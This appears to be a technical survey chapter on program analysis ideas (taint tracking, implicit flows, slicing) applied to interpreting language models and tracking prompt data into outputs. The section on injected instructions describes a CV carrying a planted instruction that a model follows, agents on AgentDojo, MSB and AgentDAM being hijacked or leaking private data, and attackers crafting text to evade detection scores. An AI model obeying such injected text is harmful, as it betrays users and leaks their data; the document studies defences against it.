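The correction that Zhang and Wang tested omits the factor $M'$, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output. In G, only the sigmoid is nonlinear, but its output is multiplied by 14, so the full second derivative is 14 times the sigmoid's own. If $M'$ varies from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low even when the neuron's own function causes most of the error.

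Zhang and Wang's other results suggest that the activation function does matter. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to its input but only 4.3% for patches to its output.

The correction works wherever the curvature arises because it uses the full Hessian. It doesn't need to construct that enormous matrix, since differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly. The calculation takes about three times as much computation as attribution patching.

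The second term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

which compares the second term with the first. For G's first input it is 15, so an analyst would know to distrust the estimate, even though the correction itself doesn't help much. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those it flagged were that far off. This makes the score useful for choosing what to check, but not for deciding which estimates are wrong.

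For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into steps and apply the correction at each one. On G, five steps give −7.6 and ten give −14.5. In theory, the remaining error for $K$ steps is at most proportional to $1/K^2$, but the bound depends on how quickly the Hessian changes along the path. When they estimated that rate from three points, the resulting bound for the one-step correction failed in 18% of cases in GPT-2 small and 5% in Gemma-2-2B, so the estimated bound is not a guarantee.

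### How much the corrections help

The table shows Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads on some of their tasks. Each figure is the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
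| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

The correction usually helps, but on Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Using five steps takes the same compute as integrated gradients. Across nine tasks, the five-step method was significantly better on two and not significantly different on the other seven.

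Some errors remain large whichever method is used. Integrated gradients should approach the exact answer as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Zhang and Wang don't settle whether the metric changes too sharply along the path for 35 samples to capture, or whether some of the measured error comes from something other than curvature.

Better estimates can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, part of the known IOI circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, while the corrected estimate is 0.404, which ranks it 12th. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation with the true order barely changes, from 0.568 before the correction to 0.567 after. The correction mostly helps with heads near the cut-off for inclusion.

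Zhang and Wang also tested whole circuits on the MIB benchmark. The five-step method did better than EAP and EAP-IG on both faithfulness measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG did better on one measure and EAP on the other.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Another option is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that attribution patching's errors follow patterns. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign, and a component's errors tend to be similar across prompts for the same task.

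For a single prompt, their method exactly measures a sample of components chosen to include both large and small estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled errors were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5, it would add 0.3, so the one extreme error wouldn't affect the correction. The method uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

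With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The median correction wouldn't fix the estimate for an unmeasured gate like the one in G, because its error is enormous and unlike most of the others.

Using several prompts helps more, at least for average effects. Zhang and colleagues measured each head's average error, the exact effect minus the estimate, on a few calibration prompts. They then added this error to the head's average estimate on new prompts. For factual recall in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. They project that the calibration will save more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts, so it suits large surveys of a task better than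 studying a single prompt.

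## Implicit flows through branches and gating in networks

On inputs (2, 7), program P outputs 0, and the taint rules from the previous section leave that 0 unmarked. Yet changing the first input from 2 to 5 changes the output to 14. The first input affects the output through the test at line 5, which determines whether line 6 runs. In an implicit flow like this one, information passes through the program's choice of branch rather than through copied or computed data. To track implicit flows, a tool has to know which instructions each branch controls.

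### Control dependence from postdominance

In a control-flow graph with one exit, instruction A postdominates instruction B if every path from B to the exit passes through A. Every instruction postdominates itself. This makes the earlier definition of control dependence exact. An instruction depends on a branch if it meets two conditions:

- It postdominates at least one of the instructions that can come directly after the branch.
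- It does not postdominate the branch itself.

Two paths lead from line 5 of P to the end: 5, 6, 7, 8 and 5, 7, 8. Lines 7 and 8 are on both, so they postdominate line 5 and don't depend on it. Line 6 is on only the first path, so it doesn't postdominate line 5. But it directly follows line 5 when the test fails, and it postdominates itself, so it depends on line 5.

The paths rejoin at line 7, the first instruction after the branch that postdominates it. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) defines the branch's standard scope as whatever executes between the branch and this point. Many dynamic taint trackers keep the marks of tested values on a stack. They add a mark when a scope begins, remove it when the scope ends, and apply it to everything the program writes in between. *HardTaint* (2024) gives the same rule for single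 instructions.

On (5, 7), line 6 runs within the scope of line 5, so r3 gets the marks of both inputs. On (2, 7), nothing runs between lines 5 and 7, and the output still has no mark.

### A branch not taken

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, gave an even shorter example:

```
y = 1
if x = 0 then y = 0
```

If x can only be 0 or 1, y always ends up equal to x. But when x is 1, the second assignment never runs, so a tool that follows only executed instructions finds no link between x and y.

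They solved this by checking the program at compile time. The programmer gives each variable a security class, such as secret or public. For an if-statement, information must be allowed to flow from every variable in the condition to every variable that either branch assigns, even if the assignment never runs. Suppose P's first input is secret and its output is public. If r3 is public, P breaks the rule at line 5, because a secret test controls an assignment to r3. If r3 is secret, P breaks the rule at line 8. The compiler therefore rejects P regardless of its inputs.

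In structured source code, the compiler can determine a condition's scope from the text. Denning and Denning note that code with unrestricted jumps needs a control-flow analysis first. Machine code has only jumps, so it needs this analysis too. *oo7* (2018), a defence against Spectre attacks, applies a similar rule to binaries. When a branch tests marked data, the tool marks every instruction that depends on the branch and everything those instructions write.

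The static rule also reports flows that can't happen. It rejects `if x = 0 then if x != 0 then y = z` when z is not allowed to flow to y, even though no run copies z to y. An exact rule is impossible for the same reason that no algorithm can resolve every computed jump.

### The cost of tracking every branch

In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) measured how much these flows matter in practice. They ran JLift, a static analysis tool for Java, on three login methods from an SSH library and three routines from a cryptography library. They labelled passwords and keys as secret and outputs as public, then checked the alarms by hand.

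JLift raised 887 alarms. Explicit flows caused 17 of them, all genuine. Implicit flows caused the other 870, of which 145 were genuine and 725 were false. A tool that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms but missed 145 of the 162 leaks.

Most of the false alarms came from exceptions, which create branches the programmer never wrote. If code that runs only for valid usernames might crash on a null pointer, a crash would reveal that the username is valid. JLift has to raise an alarm unless it can prove that the pointer is never null. Exceptions accounted for 845 of the 870 implicit alarms, and 85% of those were false. The false alarm rate for ordinary conditionals was 30%, but from only 25 alarms.

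King and colleagues counted an alarm as genuine if the path it reported could run. A path can run without revealing anything, for example if both outcomes of a test assign the same value, so some of the 145 may not have been useful to an attacker. They also chose code where they expected implicit leaks to be common.

Dynamic tools have a similar problem. Penumbra, for example, looks for the inputs responsible for a failure. According to Hough and Bell, its developers found that when it tracked control flow, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs.

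### Tracking only some branches

*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) proposed passing marks through only some branches. According to Hough and Bell, it uses symbolic execution to look for "culprit" flows, which occur on paths that only one input value can reach. For example, a program might replace each "+" in its input with a space. It makes that assignment only when the character is "+", so the output reveals the input exactly. Line 5 of P wouldn't qualify, because every first input above 3 leads to line 6. P's output would therefore lack the first input's mark even on (5, 7).

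Choosing the right branches doesn't fully solve the problem, because a branch's scope can be too wide. In an example from Hough and Bell, the function that replaces "+" also throws an exception if it finds a space. One path from the branch therefore leaves the function early, and the paths rejoin only at the function's exit. On "Hello+World", the mark of the "+" correctly reaches the new space but then spreads to all five letters of "World". Their tool, Conflux, uses narrower scopes and limits how marks spread in loops. It had the highest F1 score on 43 of 48 tests.

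Many tools still ignore implicit flows. *Mystra* (2026) does so for the six classes of vulnerability it covers, because tracking these flows has not been shown to improve detection and had an overhead of 36.7 times in earlier work. *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) argues, on more principled grounds, that access checks and exception handling routinely cause implicit flows, so ignoring these flows lets an analyst concentrate on definite vulnerabilities. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding bugs in ordinary software, but someone writing a malicious program could use an implicit flow on purpose.

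Observing many runs of a program can also help detect implicit flows. The Neutaint paper (She et al.) gives an example from TinyXML, a small XML parser, in which a value depends on the input only through branches. Neutaint can learn this dependence because its training runs take different branches.

### Relevant slicing

Dynamic slicing has the same limitation, so the slice of P on (2, 7) keeps only lines 4 and 8. Someone who expected 14 and got 0 would need to look at line 5.

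Relevant slicing adds a branch if it ran between the definition that supplied the value and the use of that value, and if its other outcome could have led to a new definition of the same variable. Line 5 qualifies because it ran between lines 4 and 8 and its other outcome leads to line 6, which sets r3. The slice then includes whatever the branch depends on, which adds line 1. The resulting slice is lines 1, 4, 5 and 8.

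The relevant slice leaves out lines 2, 3 and 6, so it shows that the test matters but not what the output would have been if the test had gone the other way. Computing the slice also requires static information about code that didn't run, so an imprecise pointer analysis can add branches that don't matter.

### Turning a branch into arithmetic

*Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) handles implicit flows by adding a pretend read of the branch's condition to every assignment the branch controls, before analysing the program. Ordinary data-flow analysis then carries the mark from the condition to the assigned variable.

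We can go further and remove the branch from P by replacing lines 5 and 6:

```
(5) c = 1 if r1 > 3, otherwise 0
(6) r3 = c * r4
```

On (2, 7), line 6 now computes 0 × 14 = 0. The new program has the same outputs as P, but the basic taint rules mark c with the first input and r3 with both inputs. The condition is now an operand, so the analysis no longer needs a rule for control dependence.

Denning and Denning define a flow from x as explicit if the operations that cause it don't depend on the value of x. Every flow within a dense transformer's forward pass is explicit, because the pass performs the same operations whatever the input. Expert selection in a mixture-of-experts model is an exception, because the router branches on its input to select which experts run.

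Unexecuted code therefore can't cause a flow to be missing from the graph of a forward pass. But researchers often measure the graph's connections with derivatives, which can miss a gate's influence.

### Four kinds of gate

The simplest gate is the ReLU, a common activation function for neurons:

$$h = \max(0, z), \qquad \frac{dh}{dz} = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is both the data and the quantity that controls the gate, and the derivative depends only on its sign. If $z = x - 3.5$, then at $x = 2$ the output and the derivative are both 0, so the derivative shows no influence from $x$, yet raising $x$ to 5 changes the output to 1.5.

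Many recent language models use MLP units with a separate gate. A common version computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after applying a function called SiLU to the first:

$$h = g\,\sigma(g)\,u$$

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = g\,\sigma(g), \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = u\,\sigma(g)\bigl(1 + g(1 - \sigma(g))\bigr)$$

Both derivatives depend on the controlling quantity $g$, and both are close to 0 when $g$ is very negative. If $u$ is 14 and $g$ is −10, the derivative with respect to $g$ is about −0.006. For a change in $g$ from −10 to 10, this derivative gives a predicted fall of 0.11 in $h$, but $h$ actually rises by 140. When $g$ is large and positive, the derivative with respect to $g$ is close to $u$, so the gate's effect is visible. The sigmoid gate in G is worse in this respect because it is flat at both ends, so attribution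 patching fails even when the gate is open.

In attention, the gate is the softmax denominator, which makes each position's weight depend on every other position's score. If position $j$ has score $s_j$, weight $A_j$ and value $v_j$, and the head's weighted mix is $r$, then

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - r)$$

The score has its own influence on the result, but the derivative with respect to the score is small when the weight is close to 0. It is also small when the weight is close to 1, because $r$ then almost equals $v_j$. In the earlier example with values 10, 20 and 30, the third position had a score of 0 and a weight of 0.016. Its derivative is 0.29, so raising its score to 6 should change the result by about 1.8, but the result rises by 16, from 11.5 to 27.5.

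Normalisation is a gate that every component shares. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the stream $x$ by the root mean square of its $d$ entries. Leaving out learned scaling factors and a small constant that prevents division by zero, we have

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{\hat{x}_i \hat{x}_j}{d}\right)$$

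where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The controlling quantity is $\rho$, and the second term in the brackets is the effect of $x_j$ on it. If one entry is much larger than all the others, its normalised value barely responds to further increases, so this gate can saturate too.

Normalisation can also hide an influence from the gradient without saturating. The stream (3, 3, 0) has a root mean square of 2.45, so normalisation changes its first entry from 3 to 1.22. If a component adds 6 to the third entry, the root mean square rises to 4.24 and the normalised first entry falls to 0.71. But the derivative of the normalised first entry with respect to the third entry is exactly 0 at the starting point, because the normalised third entry, $\hat{x}_3$, is 0 there.

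### A token that matters without being read

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, show how far this can go in attention. For one head, they write the derivative of the output at position $t$ with respect to the normalised stream at an earlier position $s$ as

$$A_{ts}\,W_O\left[W_V + \frac{(v_s - r_t)\,q_t^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d}}\right]$$

where $q_t$ is the query at position $t$ and $d$ is now the dimension of the head. The first term in the brackets is the effect through the value at $s$, and the second is the effect through the key. Both are multiplied by $A_{ts}$, the weight that the head gives to $s$. The formula might suggest that a position with almost no weight has almost no influence.

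Their counterexample is a head with two positions. One holds a number $u$ and has a score of $20u$, and the other always has a score of 0. The values at the two positions favour different output tokens. When $u$ is −1, the first position's weight is

$$\sigma(-20) \approx 0.000000002$$

and the model outputs the token that the second position favours. When $u$ is 1, nearly all the weight moves to the first position and the output changes.

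Suppose the first position's value is 1, the second's is −1, and the model outputs "yes" if the weighted mix is positive and "no" otherwise. At $u = -1$ the answer is "no", and the derivative of the mix with respect to $u$ is about 0.00000008. Based on that derivative, changing $u$ to 1 should raise the mix by less than a millionth, but it raises the mix by almost 2 and changes the answer to "yes". Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through a branch not taken. Similarly, when P runs on (2, 7), line 4 supplies the answer only because the first input was too small to lead to a different answer.

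This head is a mathematical construction, and real models may rarely behave this way. Xu and colleagues examined 11,746 cases in which the output of Qwen3-8B reflected part of its prompt. In every case, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave that part a weight of 0.01 or more. However, language models had labelled each case by reading one prompt and one output, so they could easily have missed an influence that becomes visible only when the input changes.

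The softmax that turns logits into probabilities can also hide influences. If two tokens have logits $20u$ and 0, and $u$ is 1, the derivative of the first token's log-probability with respect to $u$ is about 0.00000004, yet changing $u$ to −1 makes the second token the more likely one. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the logit difference, whose derivative of 20 correctly predicts a fall of 40. There is no equally simple fix for a saturated gate inside the network.

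### Resetting a state-space layer

Some language models replace many of their attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running state from token to token. In a layer of the Mamba2 type, each head computes

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{ts}\,x_s, \qquad K_{ts} = (C_t^\top B_s)\,\exp\Bigl(a\sum_{k=s+1}^{t}\Delta_k\Bigr)\,\Delta_s$$

plus a term that depends only on position $t$. Here $x_s$ is the head's input at position $s$, $B_s$ controls how it enters the state, and $C_t$ controls how the output reads the state. The number $a$ is negative, so each token $k$ shrinks everything already in the state by a factor of $e^{a\Delta_k}$. The step size $\Delta_k$ depends on the input.

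A token at position $m$ can therefore affect a later output in two ways. Its own write contributes $K_{tm}x_m$, and its decay shrinks all the earlier writes. Xu and colleagues prove that removing only the decay would change the output by

$$\left(e^{|a|\Delta_m} - 1\right)\sum_{s<m} K_{ts}\,x_s$$

This amount doesn't depend on how strongly the output reads token $m$. Suppose earlier tokens would contribute 14 to the output, $a$ is −1, and token $m$ has a step size of 10. If $B_m$ is perpendicular to $C_t$, the token's own write contributes nothing, but its decay still multiplies the 14 by 0.000045, leaving 0.0006. In terms of reaching definitions, the token nearly kills every earlier write.

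The step size does appear in the derivative, but the derivative understates the reset's effect because the reset has already shrunk the earlier writes to 0.0006. At that point, the derivative with respect to the step size is only −0.0006. Extrapolating from it, reducing the step from 10 to 0 would add 0.006, but the reduction would actually restore almost all of the 14.

Attention has no separate channel like this for small changes. A position can reduce the weights of other positions only through its own term in the softmax denominator, so this effect shrinks as its own weight does. Attention weights alone therefore can't account for all the influence in a model that also has state-space layers.

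### Measuring across the threshold

In G, the first input is an ordinary operand of the sigmoid, so an analyst needs no additional rule to connect it to the output. But an analyst who changes that input will see its influence only if the change crosses the threshold. Changing it from 2 to 1 leaves the output very close to 0, while changing it to 5 raises the output to almost 14. Activation patching therefore depends on a contrasting prompt that opens or closes the gate. The value passed to the sigmoid can help an analyst choose one. When the first input is 2, that value is 10 × (2 − 3.5) = −15, so the gate is firmly closed, and the first input must rise by 1.5 to open it halfway.

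## Tracking data from prompt to output in a language model

Many programs now call a language model as one step in a larger task. A customer-service program might build a prompt from a customer's email, the company's refund rules and a private note about the account, then send the model's answer to the customer. Before sending it, the program needs to check whether the private note affected the answer.

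For an ordinary library function, an analyst can work out from the code which arguments affect the result, and a taint tracker can use that summary. Nobody can derive such a summary from a language model's weights. The safest rule is to give the model's output the taint marks of every input. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this is all that systems can currently assume, and passing marks through a language model more precisely remains an open problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls the rule sound but possibly too conservative.

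The marks also accumulate, which is known as label creep. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and adds each tool's result to its next prompt. Once it has read one untrusted web page, every later action carries the "untrusted" mark. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of agents and varied the agents' number, type and connections. Better designs reduced the loss of usefulness but couldn't fully prevent it.

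The rule is usually right for a single call. Xu and colleagues, who built Sightline to replace it, found that only 12% to 14% of the values that programs put into prompts did not reach the answer. Much of the harm therefore probably comes from repeating the error over many calls.

### Local flow and visible use

Researchers disagree about what counts as a flow. Xu and colleagues use the definition in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), which says that an input reaches the answer if the answer copies or transforms it, or if it determines something about the answer, such as a decision or a format. An input doesn't reach the answer if the model ignores it or refuses the request. This definition concerns visible use, so a person or another language model can apply it by reading the prompt and the answer.

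The alternative is local flow, which measures how much a tiny change to the input would alter the model's predictions. The two can differ sharply. Suppose a model reads a glowing review and answers "positive" with a probability of 0.9999. The review determined the answer, but a tiny change to it would barely alter the probability. Similarly, the first input of program P determines the output on (5, 7), but changing that input from 5 to 5.1 would leave the output the same.

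### Geometric Information Flow

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures local flow from a span, a run of neighbouring tokens in the prompt. The measure is based on a hypothetical experiment that adds random noise $U$, with variance $\tau$ in every coordinate, to the span's embeddings and then samples the next token $Y$. The flow is the mutual information $I(U;Y)$, the amount of information $Y$ contains about the noise. It is zero if the noise has no effect on the token.

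Calculating this exactly would mean averaging over all possible noise, so they use derivatives. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the span's embeddings. Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix and $p$ the vector of next-token probabilities. Then

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\,W J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M)$$

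The product $WJ$ converts a small change in the span into a change in the logits, and the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how much that change alters the probabilities.

For example, suppose the span is a single number $u$ that gives two tokens logits of $2u$ and 0. Then $M = 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first token's probability. At $u = 0$ both tokens are equally likely and $M$ is 1, so with $\tau = 0.01$ the flow is about 0.005. At $u = 5$ the first token has a probability of 0.99995 and $M$ is 0.00018.

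The main theorem gives an upper bound:

$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau)$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. The proof first compares the noisy predictions with the original prediction instead of with their own average, which can only overstate the flow. For small noise, this comparison comes to $\tau/2$ times the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries, and the formula above differs from that only by terms in $\tau^2$. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematics.

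The measure is called "locally sound", which is much weaker than soundness in program analysis. The theorem covers how vanishingly small noise around one prompt affects one token. It doesn't cover replacing a word, because that moves the embedding a fixed distance.

Building $J$ takes thousands of backward passes, one for each dimension of the hidden state. Štorek and colleagues instead estimate the trace of $M$ by sending random vectors through the model and back. Ranking the tokens takes very few vectors. On 150 output tokens, the setting that used the least compute gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.957 with the exact ones. The size of the flow is harder to estimate. By their formula, it would take 38 vectors to get within 50% of the true trace with 95% probability.

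### Finding injected instructions and leaks

In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the model follows it. GIF assigns 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

To test this more widely, Štorek and colleagues ran six open-weight models on three sets of agent tasks. AgentDojo and MSB contain injected instructions like the one in the CV, while AgentDAM tests whether agents leak private data. For each action, they took the 5 to 50 input tokens with the highest scores and calculated the share that came from the injected instruction or the private data. They then checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent broke the rules.

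The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run. Guessing would give 50%. The first figure in each cell uses 5 tokens and the second uses 50.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 75% to 91% | 84% to 92% | 64% to 75% |
| Gradient of the chosen token's logit | 73% to 90% | 84% to 92% | 61% to 74% |
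| RTBAS, based on attention | 56% to 84% | 53% to 76% | 54% to 57% |

These results don't show the near-perfect recall claimed in the abstract, especially for private data. The plain gradient does almost as well as GIF, so the Fisher matrix adds little here.

The rankings are still useful for deciding what to check. Štorek and colleagues gave a language model only the one to three spans with the most flow and asked it to allow or deny each action. Its scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the whole run. With one span, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB.

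Some apparent errors may come from the benchmark's labels. In one run, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address but not the email the attacker had asked for, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the address to the injected instruction, which seems right.

### Learning which heads to count

Attention weights are cheaper to obtain than gradients, because the forward pass already computes them. But averaging them over all heads gives poor results on some models. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of text $s$ the score

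$$\sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens.

They count an input as influential if removing it makes the answer less likely. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, they take 2,000 examples, remove random parts of each one 32 times, and fit the scores to the resulting changes. This requires about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that repeat the removals for every answer.

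### Sightline's routing bound

Xu and colleagues also use attention, but they first prove what can be inferred from it. The derivative of a head's output at position $t$ with respect to an earlier position $s$, given in the previous section, has the attention weight $A_{ts}$ as a factor. The size of the derivative is therefore at most $A_{ts}c_{ts}$, where $c_{ts}$ depends on the head's matrices and activations.

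They extend this bound through the layers. Let $b_j$ be an upper limit on how strongly the stream at position $j$ responds to a small change in the chosen input. It starts at 1 for the input's own positions and 0 everywhere else. Each layer updates it to

$$b_j^{\text{new}} = g_j\,b_j + m_j\sum_{i<j} w_{ji}\,b_i$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the sum of $A_{ji}c_{ji}$ over the layer's heads. The factors $g_j$ and $m_j$ limit how much the layer can amplify changes already at position $j$ and changes arriving from earlier positions.

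This works like taint tracking with numbers in place of marks. Suppose the input is at position 1, the answer begins at position 3, there is one head per layer, and $g$, $m$ and $c$ are all 1. In the first layer, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.5, and position 3 gives it 0.1. The limits become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. In the second layer, position 3 gives weights of 0.2 to position 1 and 0.6 to position 2, so its limit rises to

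$$0.1 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

Half of this comes directly from position 1 and half travels through position 2.

If no chain of attention connects an input to the answer, the limit is 0 and the input has no local flow. But softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in a model with ordinary attention this test never rules out an earlier input. The limits can also be too large to be useful. If $g$ were 2 in each of 36 layers, a change could grow by a factor of 69 billion. A small attention weight doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant either, as the head with the saturated gate showed.

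### From reading to a decision

Sightline therefore decides which marks to remove by measuring how much attention the answer's positions give directly to each input, rather than by using the bound. For each head, it records the average, the peak, and the input's share of the attention given to the prompt, which makes 3,456 numbers for Qwen3-8B. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples, combines their logarithms into one score. Ignoring the indirect routes seems to lose little, because on Qwen3-8B the direct route accounts for a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input.

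The regression has to allow negative coefficients, because one head can cancel what another copies. Suppose head A gives weights of 0.6 to input X and 0.4 to input Y, while head C attends only to X and writes −0.6 times what A would write if it attended only to X. X's contributions cancel, so only Y affects the answer. But both heads attend more to X than to Y, so a score that always rises with attention can't rank Y above X.

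Xu and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which turns any score into a decision with a known average error rate. They group related repositories into families and draw one true flow at random from each. With 999 families and a target miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A true flow from a new family is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

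This holds only if new programs resemble the calibration programs, and only on average. An attacker who writes text to get a low score breaks the first condition.

### Results on open-source programs

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on 8,105 input-answer pairs and tested it on 4,918 new pairs for each of four models. The test prompts came from 2,103 repository families that were not in the training data. The researchers couldn't record real values, so they had a language model write plausible ones based on the surrounding code. Three other language models labelled the flows and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote.

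At a miss rate of about 1%, Sightline removed 65.6% of the false flows on Qwen3-8B, 58.5% on Granite 4.2 3B, 61.6% on Gemma 4 E2B and 43.9% on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Nemotron has attention in only 4 of its 42 layers. When the calibration data came from a different collection of programs, Sightline removed between 43.8% and 60.1% of the false flows.

Since false flows are only 12% to 14% of the total, this removes roughly 5% to 9% of all marks. The benefit may be larger for an agent that makes many calls. In a test on 120 steps of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, with a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary marks. A policy of blocking risky actions marked as untrusted still stopped all 34 actions that carried out an attack. The attacks came from AgentDojo, which dates from 2024, so they were not designed to evade Sightline.

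In another check, which doesn't depend on the labels, Xu and colleagues put unusual names, words, numbers and web addresses into prompts and found 476 answers that repeated them exactly. Sightline reported every one of these flows.

### Confident answers and repeated text

Xu and colleagues argue that other methods fail in two common situations. In the first, the model is almost certain of its answer. As the previous section showed, the gradient of a token's log-probability then almost vanishes, and so does the Fisher matrix in GIF. In about one in five of its answers, Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens combined less than 1% of the probability. To keep these flows, the GIF threshold has to be so close to zero that it removes almost nothing.

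The second situation arises when the same text appears twice in a prompt. Removing one copy does not change the output if the model can use the other, just as deleting one of two redundant lines did not change the earlier program's output.

The next table shows the range of results across the four models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for flows and non-flows. A method that marks everything would score about 47%. The last two columns give AUROC.

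| Method | Macro-F1 | False flows removed at 1% misses | Two extra copies | Most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81–87% | 44–66% | 99–100% | 91–96% |
| Replace the input | 79–81% | 15–22% | 88–92% | 87–90% |
| Remove the input | 75–79% | 13–19% | 54–69% | 84–89% |
| AT2 | 71–76% | 1–38% | 88–100% | 88–89% |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 60–68% | 1–12% | 63–74% | 63–75% |

As predicted, GIF does poorly when the model is confident in its answer, and removing parts of the prompt does poorly when the prompt contains repeated text. AT2 learns from such removals but uses attention to score new answers, so repeated text affects it less.

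The test leaves out the plain logit gradient, which nearly matched GIF in the earlier table. Logit gradients don't vanish just because the model is confident, so this method might have done better than GIF.

The definition of flow also affects the comparison, because the labels record visible use, which GIF and AT2 weren't designed to detect. When Xu and colleagues retrained AT2 on their labels, its Macro-F1 rose to between 76% and 81%, so the mismatch explains only part of AT2's deficit.

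### The lack of independent tests

GIF and Sightline each outperformed the other methods in their own developers' evaluations. Both papers tested GIF on AgentDojo but got different results. Štorek and colleagues report an average AUROC of 75% to 91% for GIF at detecting violations. Xu and colleagues measured 84.6% for Sightline at detecting actions that carried out an attack, and at most 73.6% for each of the seven other methods, including GIF. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues used their own implementation of GIF and scored single actions instead of whole runs.

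No outside group seems to have tested either method. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares four other methods, including ContextCite, a removal-based method that Sightline also outperformed. It examines whether they can distinguish between what an answer took from the prompt and what the model learned in training. Labels based on visible use have the same problem. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France and the answer repeats this, a reader can't tell whether the model needed the document.

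A program doesn't have to rely entirely on the estimate. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that selects the inputs that influenced an answer, then runs the model again with only those. If a private note is left out, the new answer can't copy it, so wrongly leaving out an input makes the answer worse instead of causing a leak. The choice of what to leave out may still depend on the note, which would be an implicit flow.

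## Concolic execution and attribution graphs for one prompt

Methods such as GIF and Sightline estimate which parts of a prompt reached an answer, but they don't recover the steps in between. Concolic execution recovers the steps between a program's input and output by following one run and building a formula for what it computes. An attribution graph does something similar for a language model on one prompt, using weighted links between features.

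### A run with formulas alongside

The word "concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". A concolic tool runs a program on ordinary inputs and keeps a formula beside each value that depends on them. At every branch that tests such a value, it also records the condition that sent execution the way it went. If $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs of program P, a run on (5, 7) gives:

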